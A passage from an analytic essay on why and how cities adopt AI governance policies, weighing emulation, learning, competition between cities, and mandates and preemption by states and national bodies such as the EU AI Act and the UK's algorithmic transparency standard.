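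In *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI*, Liu (2026) found a similar pattern in 24 documents, mostly from major cities. The vast majority set out guiding principles, typically including transparency, accountability, fairness and safety, but only seven named prohibited uses. Cities also meant different things by the same word. In Spokane, transparency means that people can understand an AI system and that its data and workings are documented. San José's definition includes telling the public what a system is for.

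Principles have spread much further than bans, which is roughly what a skeptic would predict. Adopting a principle requires almost nothing of a city, while a ban may force some department to give up a tool. But Liu also describes policies that look far from ceremonial. Long Beach prohibits products by name, including DeepSeek and the meeting assistants Otter.ai and Read AI, over concerns about privacy, security and transparency. A city that only wanted to look respectable would have had little reason to go into such detail.

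Both comparisons probably understate copying. They include only governments that had published something, and Liu warns that smaller municipalities are likely underrepresented. The smoking study found stronger emulation in small cities, so the places most likely to copy may be largely missing.

Neither comparison measured how much wording the policies share, but *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) does this for the AI guidance that US states give their schools. It counts the runs of five, eight and ten words that each pair of documents shares. Two documents could easily share five words such as "in accordance with state law" by chance, but they are much less likely to share many runs of ten. A second measure catches paraphrase by scoring how close pairs of sentences are in meaning. The paper shows passages that the West Virginia and Utah guidance shares with a template from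 TeachAI, an initiative on AI in schools. The same method would work on city policies, although the counts alone don't show who copied whom.

### Why similar texts fit both emulation and learning

If researchers ran this test on every city policy in the country and found copying everywhere, either emulation or learning could explain the result, as with Kingsland's data center ordinance. A city that had carefully studied San José's experience and liked the results would have good reason to keep San José's wording, which lawyers had already reviewed and staff had tried.

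Bayes' rule shows how little the similarity is worth as evidence. Let *E* stand for emulation, *L* for learning and *S* for a text close to the model:

$$\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(L\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(S\mid L)}\times\frac{P(E)}{P(L)}$$

As an invented example, if 90% of emulating cities and 80% of learning cities end up with a text close to the model, the first fraction on the right is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, and the only ones possible, should raise the probability of emulation only from 50% to about 53%.

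Some of the similarity may come from shared state and federal sources rather than from policies spreading between cities. News From The States reported that some local guidelines mirror state legislation. In May 2026, the Municipal Research and Services Center, which advises local governments in Washington State, compiled AI policies from the state's cities and counties. StateTech (2026) reported that compliance with public records rules was among the most common themes. Cities under the same records law would probably mention it even if none had read another's policy. The similarities CDT found could also come partly from shared sources, since the policies drew on federal and state guidance as well as on each other.

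Boxenbaum and Jonsson see the same problem throughout the research on organizations. When a practice spreads quickly, scholars often infer that organizations are seeking legitimacy, but learning or a simple bandwagon effect could make it spread just as quickly. The question Burns kept hearing, about what other cities are doing, is also ambiguous. An official who asks it may want a respectable model to copy, or may want to know how things turned out.

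Decoupling theory makes a more distinctive prediction about what happens after adoption, and policy texts can't test it. Someone would have to check whether documents in Santa Cruz County carry the required notice, or whether Lebanon has ever disciplined anyone. Interviews by Johnson and colleagues give the skeptics some support, since in some cities the staff who reviewed AI purchases had no power to stop them.

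Even full compliance with a safeguard might not make it effective. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a newer idea, means-end decoupling, in which an organization faithfully follows a rule that does little to achieve its purpose. A city might collect and file a form from every vendor even though nobody on its staff can tell a good answer from a bad one. One of the studies they review argues that this is especially likely where outsiders find it hard to see what is happening, as is the case with much of AI.

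### A copied policy as a first step

Defenders of copying can accept much of this and still think a city should copy a policy rather than have none. A policy usually makes some official responsible for AI, and that official can then ask for a budget. The policy also gives managers rules to enforce and residents grounds to complain when the city ignores them.

There is good evidence that a symbolic structure can become a real one. In a 1992 study, Lauren Edelman looked at organizations that had responded to American equal employment and affirmative action laws largely for show. The people hired into the new positions took their jobs seriously, even where employers had meant the positions to be symbolic. They built up the formal structures, worked out what compliance meant, and eventually changed how their organizations behaved. Boxenbaum and Jonsson suggest this happens because most people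 refuse to see their own role as merely symbolic.

Copying the form without the practice can also do harm. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a company whose compliance program had no connection with how its salespeople worked. The program made the company look sound while bad sales practices spread, until there were too many to hide. A copied AI policy could do similar harm if a council took it as proof that somebody was checking the city's systems.

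Two features of Edelman's case are often missing from local AI policies. The organizations she studied hired people to do the new work, whereas Culver City gave a chief AI officer's duties to officials who already had other jobs. A chief information officer with a full workload can neglect the AI policy without feeling that their job is just for show. Edelman's organizations were also under legal pressure, while many cities have adopted AI policies voluntarily.

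Without a law behind it, a copied policy needs some other pressure to make a city follow it. The research that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review found less decoupling of policy from practice where powerful people inside an organization cared about the practice, or where outsiders were likely to check. But few outsiders may have the means to do so. Cath and Jansen observe that turning transparency into accountability often falls to a small group of experts, civil society organizations and investigative journalists, who are short of money and time.

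## The case that rivalry between cities decides

Competition between cities may also affect whether they adopt AI safeguards. A mayor who hopes to attract AI companies has a reason to avoid rules that might put them off, while one who hopes to attract cautious residents, or staff who want to work somewhere careful, has a reason to adopt some. The theory is therefore only useful if it predicts whether competition will encourage or discourage a given rule.

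### Two cities and one rule

Suppose two neighboring cities, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt an AI rule. The table shows four versions of this decision. The numbers are invented and stand for whatever a council cares about, such as jobs, taxes and safety. After running costs, the rule is worth 3 to a city that adopts it in the first three versions and −1 in the last. Each pair gives A's payoff and then B's. If only B adopts, the payoffs are the reverse of those when only A adopts.

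| If only A adopts | Both adopt | Only A adopts | Neither adopts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 3, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | Both adopt |
| Firms worth 5 move to B | 3, 3 | −2, 5 | 0, 0 | Neither adopts |
| Firms worth 5 move to B, which spends 3 on incentives to win them | 3, 3 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 | Both adopt or neither does |
| Residents and staff worth 2 move to A | −1, −1 | 1, −2 | 0, 0 | Both adopt |

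When firms move to avoid the rule, A does better without it whatever B does. A gets 0 instead of −2 if B has no rule, and 5 instead of 3 if B has one. The same is true for B, so neither city adopts the rule, although both would prefer to have it together. This is the race to the bottom that people usually worry about. When residents and staff move toward the rule, each city does better with it whatever the other does, so both adopt a rule that neither wanted.

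Incentives change the game. A still won't go first, but if B adopts, A gets 3 by following and only 2 by paying to lure B's firms. This is the only version that involves policy diffusion, since in the others neither city's best choice depends on what its rival does. In general, let *b* be what the rule is worth to a city, *L* what the city loses by adopting alone, and *G* what it gains by holding out once its rival has adopted. A city will go first if *b* is greater than *L*, and will follow if *b* is greater than *G*. Rivalry therefore carries a rule from one city to the other only if

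$$G < b < L$$

Even then, something else, such as a scandal, has to persuade one of them to start.

The smoking study suggests that real cities may be in this position. Cities with rule-free neighbors were less likely to restrict smoking, which implies that they feared losing customers. Shipan and Volden found no sign that cities held back to draw customers from neighbors that already had rules. In the notation above, *L* was substantial and *G* was close to zero. If the same is true of AI, cities are mostly afraid to go first, and a group of them could solve the problem by adopting safeguards together.

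### Which rules could drive a firm away

Most local AI safeguards give a firm no reason to leave. A use policy binds the city's own staff, and a purchasing requirement applies to every vendor that sells to the city, wherever it is based. A chatbot company that moved from San José to Oakland would still have to fill in San José's form to sell to the city of San José. *L* is therefore close to zero. A city might still worry that a strict policy makes it look slow, or that it will lose employees who like the tools, but these are weaker reasons to avoid safeguards than a shrinking tax base would be.

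Rules on private employers and developers, such as New York City's hiring-audit law, are different because a firm can sometimes escape them by moving. Shipan and Volden's smoking study supports this distinction. They expected competition to matter more for indoor smoking rules, which businesses feared would make them lose customers, than for limits on young people's access to tobacco. The results supported this expectation when they left the youth rules out of the analysis.

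If rivalry between cities decides which safeguards spread, rules on a city's own AI use should spread easily, and rules on private firms should spread mainly where the firms can't leave. Landlords are a good test of the second prediction because they can't move their buildings. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 14 local laws against software that helps landlords coordinate rents, often by using competitors' private data. San Francisco's law took effect in October 2024, and Rockville, Maryland's will take effect in January 2027. The laws in neighboring Jersey City and Hoboken took effect within about a month of each other. This pattern fits the prediction but supports it only weakly, because lawsuits against the software company RealPage had given cities across the country the same reason to act.

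Rules that affect no local firm should also be easy to pass. In November 2026 the council of Bloomington, Indiana, approved limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Inside INdiana Business, *Bloomington council approves restrictions on hypothetical artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Presumably few firms in the city were developing superintelligence, so the limits were unlikely to drive many away.

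The prediction about cities' own AI use is less accurate. Many local governments still have no use policy, even though adopting one would drive away hardly any business. Fear of rivals can't explain why they lack one. A shortage of staff time, or a council that doesn't know its employees are using AI, seems a more likely reason.

### San José courts AI firms and leads on safeguards

San José competes openly for AI companies. In August 2025, it chose four startups from more than 170 applicants and gave three of them $50,000 each and the fourth $25,000. San Jose Inside's *San José Awards AI Grants to Startups Solving Community Problems* reports that applicants had to show commitment to the city, such as by planning to hire locally or lease a downtown office. Startups that lease a downtown office also pay no business tax for two years and get two free parking spaces per 1,000 square feet. The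 rest of the program's $200,000 went toward a national campaign to reach founders, with online ads aimed at recent graduates of universities such as MIT, according to an announcement by Beam, which ran the application portal.

San José's rivals are close by. San Jose Inside describes the grants as part of an intensifying contest with San Francisco, and Government Technology reported that one winner was relocating from neighboring Sunnyvale. The Registry's *Silicon Valley's Three Power Cities Are Betting Big on AI* describes a business lunch where deputy city managers from Santa Clara, San José and Sunnyvale laid out plans to defer fees and speed up approvals. These cities compete on money and speed, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they weaken their AI rules to compete.

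The grants may not have drawn many firms to San José. They are tiny compared with the roughly $6 billion valuation of the city's 91 venture-backed AI startups. One of the winners, Nayul Kim's company Clika, was already in the city, and Kim called its original choice of San José "opportunistic" in ABC7 News' *San Jose awards 4 startups with grants to find solutions*.

San José's officials treat the GovAI Coalition as part of the same strategy. Stephen Caines, the city's chief innovation officer, placed it on a "continuum" with the grants. *AI in San José*, a city web page that invites startups to move there, lists the Coalition among the attractions. It describes the Coalition's purpose as advancing "AI solutions that improve public services" and does not mention safeguards. When the council voted to make the Coalition a nonprofit, Mayor Matt Mahan said that if any city could create "the right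 regulatory and policy environment", it should be San José, as Macasero reported.

San José can court firms and promote safeguards with little conflict, because its safeguards hardly hurt local firms. Its AI policy governs city staff and the vendors they buy from, and leaves a downtown startup free to build what it likes for other customers. A shared vendor form could even help local companies, which could fill it in once and reuse it with other agencies. No direct evidence shows that this benefit motivated San José, and Mahan had other reasons to court the industry. In April 2026 he was running for governor with strong support from Silicon Valley executives.

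### What officials say about rivals

Few councils appear to have cited a rival city when they debated AI rules for their own staff. Rivals come up much more often in debates about data centers, the buildings that house the computers running AI and other online services. Data center rules are not AI safeguards, because they govern land, power and water rather than a government's use of AI. But the debates over them show how persuasive the argument from rivalry is when a lot of money is at stake.

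In August 2026 Misty Spears, a councilwoman in San Antonio, opposed a data center moratorium, arguing that it would encourage employers to take their investment "somewhere else" (City of San Antonio, *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Mahan similarly warned that summer against pushing jobs "to states with fewer environmental safeguards". An industry group, the Data Center Coalition, told San José Spotlight that a moratorium would signal that a community was "closed for business". Residents who wanted a moratorium also cited other places, asking why San José had not followed New York State and the smaller Bay Area city of Oakley.

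San José officials estimated that each large data center would bring in $3 million to $7 million a year in taxes, and the utility PG&E had agreed to fund six city posts to coordinate and speed up large energy projects. Data centers and big energy developments were the most common subject of recorded lobbying in the second half of 2026, according to KQED's *San José Council to Vote on Controversial Data Center Rules*. Even so, Focal News' *San Jose Moves to Halt New Data Centers* (2026) reported that by November Mahan and several councilmembers were backing a pause on data center approvals until the city had adopted new standards. The council was due to vote on December 8.

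Other cities also acted despite the risk of losing business:

- Seattle banned new data centers for a year in June 2026, as Hale (2026), in *Seattle votes for year-long ban on new AI data centers*, reported.
- San Francisco approved a 45-day moratorium in October, according to Sayre (2026), in *SF approves 45-day data center moratorium*.
- San Diego's council backed a temporary moratorium unanimously later that month (KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026)).
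- Memphis, where Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has driven a data center boom, rejected a one-year moratorium but passed a shorter one (CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*).

Mahan changed his position after San Francisco and San Diego had acted, as the model predicts when cities are afraid to go first. But San José residents had been protesting for months, and their protests could explain the change equally well.

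Officials may also overestimate how much rules affect where firms go. The Real Deal's *San Jose and Pittsburg hot for data center development* (2026) reports that developers were looking beyond Santa Clara to San José and Pittsburg largely because of power supply and its cost. A broker quoted by Russell (2026) named expensive electricity and long waits for a connection as major deterrents in California. But Russell also reports that the state's share of national capacity could fall from about 5% to 1% as other states approve projects faster, so approval speed probably matters too.

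Two disputes concern AI more directly. When Boston's council considered curbs on driverless taxis, a Waymo spokesperson said that Boston would be the "first major city in the world" to ban them, according to Claims Journal's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). This appealed to Boston's fear of looking backward, which has as much to do with emulation as with competition. In the other dispute, the mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora asked legislators in August 2025 to change or delay a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. They warned that it would drive jobs elsewhere and cost more than $5 million to implement, as Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025) reported. The law covered all three cities, so the rivals they had in mind were in other states.

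A company can threaten to leave whether or not it would go, so a council should not treat the threat as evidence that it would. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the argument that regulation drives companies away at the national level, where OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to places with little oversight. Cities also have some bargaining power. The Texas Tribune reports that Texas cities and counties write restrictions into their incentive agreements with developers, so a developer that wants the money must accept the restrictions.

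### Competing to use AI

Rivalry may do more to spread AI than to spread or block safeguards, because AI use is easier to show off. San José can report that AI-equipped traffic lights cut bus riders' travel times by 20% (Akinnibi (2025), *How San Jose's Mayor Is Working to Build an AI Capital*) and that its street cameras spot potholes and illegal dumping with 97% accuracy. The city also says an AI course for staff has saved 10,000 to 20,000 hours of work. When Mayor Mahan used ChatGPT to help with his job, the Associated Press covered it nationally (O'Brien (2025), *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT*). A reviewer who talks a department out of buying a bad chatbot has no comparable figure to report and is unlikely to make the news.

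Rankings and awards probably add to this imbalance. San José tells startups that it ranked first in the country for patents in 2023, but its pitch includes no ranking of how well cities check their AI. The startup grants are a partial exception, since the judges considered ethical standards along with innovation, feasibility and civic benefit. A new kind of restraint can also win attention, as the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers did. Tenzin Priyadarshi, who runs an ethics center at MIT, said he came to speak at Denver's AI summit because the city was openly discussing governance, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). But attracting a speaker doesn't show that such openness would attract employers, and later cities that publish registers can't expect the praise the first ones got.

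Vendors can start the process themselves. In April 2022, police in Round Rock, Texas, installed 30 license-plate readers, cameras that log passing vehicles, in a pilot with the company Flock Safety. The council did not vote on a contract until September, according to the City of Round Rock's *Police Partner With Flock Safety*. By then, turning down the $75,000-a-year deal would have meant giving up cameras that the police were already using. A pilot like this can work without a rival city, but officials who see a neighboring city's cameras in operation may feel that their own city is falling behind.

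### What would count as evidence

There is little direct evidence that rivalry decides which AI safeguards spread. It consists mostly of what politicians and companies say, and both have reasons to exaggerate. Theory has not made up for this lack of evidence. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theory study of AI companies, users and regulators, notes that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules but leaves competition between regulators to future work.

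A better test would repeat the smoking study with AI rules and a new definition of a rival. Ten miles is a sensible limit for diners, but a startup can choose between cities hundreds of miles apart, so researchers would need to know which cities compete for the same firms. They could learn this from grant applications or records of past moves. If rivalry matters, a city with more rivals that have no AI rules should be less likely to regulate private firms, but about as likely to adopt a policy on its own staff's use of AI. If both became less likely by the same amount, the cause would probably be something other than the fear of losing firms.

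Records from individual cities would also be useful evidence. A good example would be a draft ordinance that lost a clause after a company threatened to move to a named city, especially if the company had already worked out what the move would cost. Another would be a council memo that recommended a safeguard because a rival had just adopted it and the city no longer risked being the only one to require it.

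## The case that higher governments must compel, and how they also forbid

If cities hold back from a rule because none wants to go first, a higher government can require it of all of them at once. A mandate also reaches councils that belong to no network and have never read another city's AI policy. These are good reasons to expect coercion to decide which safeguards spread. But so far, several prominent AI mandates for public bodies do not bind local councils, and a higher government can use the same authority to stop cities from making their own rules.

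### Where voluntary adoption stops

Cities that adopt safeguards without an order from above tend to have staff who can write them and leaders who want them. Suppose that a share *c* of local governments would eventually adopt a safeguard by choice, and that a mandate would bring in a share *q* of the rest. The share that ends up with the safeguard is

$$c + q(1-c)$$

If, for illustration, *c* is 30% and *q* is 60%, the mandate raises adoption from 30% to 72%. Persuading the willing cities further would add nothing, because they would all have the safeguard already. Networks such as the GovAI Coalition can raise *c* by making a policy easier to write, but the coalition has reached at most about 1% of American local governments.

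In Canada, higher governments leave AI governance largely to municipalities. *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (Sieber, Brandusescu and van Geuns, 2026) draws on five years of presentations to a network of municipal technology staff, academics and nonprofits. It concludes that federal and provincial AI policies had little effect on municipalities, which often drafted their own or relied on existing privacy and cybersecurity rules.

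Voluntary safeguards can depend on one person. London, Ontario, built a model to predict who was at risk of chronic homelessness, and city staff worked with privacy officers on rules for monitoring and documenting it. When a single internal champion left, maintenance and oversight of the model faltered. If the law had required the safeguards, the city would have had to give the job to someone else.

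Members of such a network are presumably keener on governing AI than most municipalities, so places outside it may well do less. But Sieber and colleagues also judge AI governance in Canada to be more extensive and sophisticated at the municipal level than at the federal one. This gives opponents of mandates some support, because a badly written mandate could replace good local rules with worse ones.

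Dutch municipalities also have a lot of discretion, and they use AI heavily. Researchers counted 74 AI applications in Dutch public administration in 2019 and 266 in 2024, and municipalities accounted for 39% of those they examined, according to *Netherlands*, Verboeket and van den Brink's (2026) review of the country's law. Privacy law and the general principles of good administration apply, but no general statute governs public bodies' use of algorithms. Authorities may use them unless a specific law provides otherwise, and legislators have sometimes supplied the legal basis only after an algorithm was in use. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights called for a legal duty of transparency.

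### Duties, money and audits

A higher government can order councils to adopt a safeguard, pay them to, or send someone to check on them.

A direct duty specifies which bodies must act, what they must do and by when. Ontario's 2026 cyber security regulation is an example, although it covers neither AI specifically nor municipalities. According to the law firm BLG's guide, *Ontario introduces cyber and educational technology regulations* (2026), bodies such as hospitals, universities and school boards must assess their cyber security by July 2027 and every two years after that. They must send the province a summary within 30 days, name a senior manager as its contact, and report a critical incident within 72 hours of confirming it. Because the province has a named contact at each institution, the institution can't easily leave this work to whichever employees take an interest in it.

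A duty can also have useful side effects. A companion regulation requires Ontario's school boards to tell families which software companies receive students' personal information. A board can hardly write accurate notices without knowing what software it has, and BLG advises boards to make a complete inventory so that they can comply.

A state could set a funding condition, like the federal one on states' drinking ages, and decline to pay for a town's AI software until the town has a use policy. The town council would be formally free to refuse. The condition would put the most pressure on towns that depend on the grant and none on towns that never apply. It also wouldn't cover free accounts that workers open themselves, since the state doesn't pay for those.

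British government departments that want spending approval for certain digital projects must explain how they are meeting a transparency standard for algorithms, according to the official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). A department that is not meeting the standard is not automatically rejected, and can still get approval if it has a plausible explanation. Shenzhen, in China, instead rewards companies, offering up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register with the national regulator, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

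Audits have someone from outside examine what a council has done, which the other two instruments often lack. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the freedom of information law, recently studied how mid-sized councils were coping with requests and published advice for them in *Improving transparency* (2026). Auditors can ask about AI in the same way, including systems that a body never chose to publicize. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit collected reports of 433 AI systems from the public bodies it investigated, Verboeket and van den Brink write, and 120 of them were in use. But audits still depend on officials knowing which systems they have, and officials in many cities don't know.

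### Mandates that stop at the center

National governments have been more willing to regulate AI in general than to disclose their own use of it. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), 58% of countries have some framework for AI transparency, but only 18% require disclosure of the AI systems that government uses. Even these requirements often leave out local government. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, requires federal departments to assess automated systems that affect individuals and to publish information about them, but it does not require this of municipalities.

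Britain is the most informative case because its standard was voluntary at first and later became compulsory for some bodies. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in November 2021, is a common form on which public bodies describe what an algorithmic tool is for and how it works. The government publishes the records in a searchable collection. Pi and colleagues counted fewer than ten registered tools in 2022. The standard became mandatory for central government in February 2024, and the collection had grown to roughly 80 records by 2025. By early 2026 it had 125, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*.

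The mandate probably caused much of this increase, since the voluntary version had attracted so few records. Some of it must have come from the spread of AI itself, and some from a later promise to publish records of departments' tools by the end of 2025. The government met that promise, but the promise covered only the tools that departments had identified by March 2025. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that each organization maps its own tools. A department that overlooked a tool could therefore meet the target without recording it.

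The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) makes the standard mandatory for central departments and the agencies that serve the public. For everyone else, including councils, it is only a recommendation, although the government has said it intends to extend the requirement. Some councils submit records anyway, according to Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. Camden, in London, has one for RentSense, a tool that helps staff find tenants who are falling behind on rent and need support. Supporters of mandates expect this pattern, in which willing councils take part and nothing obliges the rest to.

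Extending the British rule to councils would leave a large gap. The rule applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. It doesn't cover a civil servant's occasional use of Microsoft Copilot to summarize meetings. Kingsland's city manager might have argued that the rule didn't cover drafting ordinances with ChatGPT either, since it is aimed at decisions about particular people or organizations and generally excludes models that support broad policy-making.

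The policy's stated reason for stopping where it does is to avoid "a disproportionate burden" on many very small agencies that were unlikely to have any relevant tools. Small councils could make the same complaint, though Camden's example suggests that at least some councils do have tools worth recording. Another reason is practical. The standard rests on government policy rather than statute, as Pi and colleagues point out, and ministers can instruct their own departments much more easily than elected councils.

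Ontario has a statute that could cover municipalities, but has not yet used it to give them any AI duties. Bill 194, passed in November 2024, created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act. The act extends to municipal institutions, according to Fasken's *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024), but leaves the details to later regulations. The province filed two regulations in March 2026, one on cyber security and one on children's data, but neither dealt with AI, according to Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026). The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* also omits municipalities from its list of covered bodies. The province's separate directive on responsible AI binds only ministries and provincial agencies.

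Christopher Parsons, the research director at Ontario's privacy commissioner, called the province's AI law "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*). Five months later, the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026) still described the law's benefits as expected "if regulations are approved". A count of AI laws would include Ontario from 2024, even though the act still imposed no AI duties on towns almost two years later.

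American state law sometimes affects local AI policies in less direct ways. Dripping Springs wrote duties under Texas law into its policy, and local policies in Washington State often mention the state's public records rules. This is coercion over a policy's contents, and it can occur even where a city was free to have no AI policy.

### Europe's duty and its delays

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, binds local authorities. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for biometric identification or for deciding who gets public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an annotated copy of the provision, a public authority that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If the authority has reason to think the system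 poses certain risks, it must stop using it and alert the supplier and the regulator. It must also check that the system is in an EU database, and may not use it if it isn't.

The European Commission's *Article 27* adds an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. Suppose a city wants software that helps staff decide benefit claims. Before using it for the first time, the city must write down:

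- where in its work staff will use the software;
- for how long and how often they will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- what specific harm it could do to them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how residents can complain.

The city then sends the results to a national regulator on a standard form. The city may rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the supplier's, and must update its own assessment if the facts change.

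None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that the European Union adopted that summer moved the date to December 2, 2027, for the uses most likely to concern a council. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities that would supervise the rules. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply for systems already on the market by the new date.

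This later deadline may also cover software bought after the cutoff. Under the amendments, if a supplier sold one copy of a model before the cutoff, later copies of the same unchanged model get the same grace period. A council could apparently buy such a copy in 2029 and wait until August 2030 to comply. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so that council's first rights assessment could come more than nine years after the proposal.

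The amendments did not delay the part of the Act that contains the duty to register systems, so that duty formally began to apply in August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But the rules that define a high-risk system, and the rule that stops authorities from using an unregistered one, don't start until December 2027, so a council probably has little to register before then.

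Councils in the EU already have some duties. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its duty to train staff about AI have applied since February 2025. The amendments softened the training duty. Organizations that use AI must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The table summarizes which of these mandates bind local governments.

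| Mandate | Main requirement | Who must comply | Local governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Registration, rights assessment, human oversight | Public authorities that use high-risk systems | Bound from December 2027, or August 2030 for systems already on the market |
| UK transparency standard | A public record of each relevant tool | Central departments and agencies that serve the public | Recommended only |
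| Ontario's 2024 act | No AI duties as of September 2026 | Public bodies that regulations name | Covered by the act, with no AI duties so far |
| Canada's federal directive | Impact assessments and publication | Federal departments | Not bound |

### When a higher government forbids local rules

Higher governments can also forbid local rules, which is called preemption. It had the largest effect of any factor in Shipan and Volden's smoking study. At the average rate of adoption they found, about 14% of cities without a given rule would adopt it within ten years. A preemption law cut the odds of adoption by 94%, which would lower that figure to below 1%.

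Preemption is more dependable than a mandate partly because a town can usually comply with it by doing nothing, while complying with a mandate may take staff, money and some understanding of AI. The main exception is when a state announces preemption in advance, as North Carolina did with smoking, and councils rush to pass rules while they still can.

A preemption law may affect some AI safeguards and not others. New York City's hiring-audit law regulates private employers, while San Francisco's facial recognition ban restricts the city's own agencies. If a state forbade its cities to regulate AI businesses, a law like New York's would be at risk. A ban like San Francisco's would probably survive, since a city manages its own affairs when it decides which tools its police may use. But if the state forbade any local rule that restricts the use of AI, both laws could be preempted, along with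 an ordinary AI use policy for city staff.

Purchasing requirements are harder to classify. They bind only vendors that choose to sell to the city, so they look like a customer's terms. But a vendor could argue that refusing to buy a product unless the company changes it is a form of regulation.

The usual argument for preemption, that companies can't follow different rules in every town, is much weaker for a city's own use of AI. A staff policy in Culver City creates no such problem for a company that sells nothing to the city. A state could therefore give businesses uniform rules and still let each city decide how its own employees use AI.

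Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, draws a similar distinction in European law. The AI Act sets common rules so that suppliers can sell across the single market, but Gill-Pedro argues that a public authority's decision not to use AI, or to assess it more thoroughly than Article 27 requires, is outside the scope of EU law. If so, a supplier that lost a sale could not challenge the decision under the EU's internal market or fundamental rights provisions. Gill-Pedro compares such decisions to "selling arrangements", a category from EU cases on the free movement of goods. No court has to accept this argument, but it would leave cities plenty of room to go beyond the Act's minimum requirements.

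A higher law can also state explicitly that it sets a minimum. Article 26 lets member states pass stricter laws on systems that identify people biometrically from existing recordings. Legislators can copy this approach to compel reluctant cities without preventing ambitious ones from going further.

Local rules may in turn affect whether a higher government acts. They can show legislators that a safeguard is workable and give them a text to start from. But they can also satisfy the residents and officials who would otherwise have campaigned hardest for a wider law. Toronto, for example, drafted its own AI policy in 2025 after looking at San José's. A good policy there might become the model for an Ontario regulation, or it might give the province's largest city less reason to ask for one.

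### Minimal compliance, inspection and penalties

The main objection to mandates is that an unwilling council will do as little as it can. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a mandate raises adoption from 30% to 72% of cities. If 70% of the cities that volunteer carry out their safeguard, but only 25% of those compelled do so, the share of cities with a working safeguard rises only from 21% to about 32%.

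Existing laws leave room for this. Article 27 doesn't require a regulator to approve a city's rights assessment before the system goes into use, so a city could file a thin one and still use the system. In Britain, nobody outside a department has to verify its records, and the department decides when a tool has changed enough for its record to need updating. Pi and colleagues found that a department can fail to register a tool and still use it, with no formal consequence. Even under Ontario's cyber security regulation, which sets firm deadlines, the province receives the reports as a source of funding and a possible coordinator and, in BLG's words, "not as an enforcement body".

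Supporters of mandates reply that this is an argument for enforcing them. If doing the work properly costs *C*, the chance of an inspection is *π* and the penalty for failing it is *F*, a council that cares only about money will do the work when

$$\pi F > C$$

Suppose a proper review costs $40,000 and the fine for skipping it is $100,000. With a 10% chance of inspection, the expected fine is $10,000, so skipping the review is cheaper. The review becomes the cheaper option only if the chance of inspection exceeds 40%. Officials also care about embarrassment and about obeying the law, so the threshold may be lower. But a city pays fines with its residents' money, which makes them a blunt way to influence the officials responsible. The EU leaves the choice of penalties to member states, which can also use warnings and other non-monetary measures.

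A more promising penalty is to stop the city from using the system. Europe's rule against unregistered systems will do this from December 2027. Compliance is easy to check, since anybody with access to the database can look the system up. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to register, because otherwise they lose their public-sector customers. But a city can't tell from registration alone whether the system suits its residents.

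China has the clearest example of a register with this kind of force, though it binds companies, not councils. A company that offers an AI service to the public must file details of its algorithm, including a security self-assessment, with the national internet regulator. A company that doesn't file may be unable to launch, and can face fines or a forced takedown. In extreme cases, those responsible can face criminal charges. Some app stores now require a registration number to list an app. Pi and colleagues found that 3,787 organizations had registered 5,822 algorithms by November 2025, and that 76% of the organizations had registered only one.

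That last figure is encouraging for supporters of mandates, because voluntary schemes tend to miss small organizations. But it is weak evidence about local governments, because a company loses income if it can't launch its product, whereas a council that can't use a chatbot can go back to answering the phone. The boom in generative AI also added to the total, and subsidies like Shenzhen's may have too. A large register doesn't prove that the filings are accurate, either. Pi and colleagues did not measure whether the system works, and they doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed technical submissions.

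Legal pressure seems to have helped turn token efforts into real ones in the organizations Lauren Edelman studied. A mandate for councils could aim for the same result by requiring each council to name a person with the time and authority to review AI. Inspectors could enforce this without understanding every algorithm, by reading the reviewer's notes on the last few purchases and checking whether the reviewer had ever turned one down.

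## Do safeguards spread as fast as AI use?

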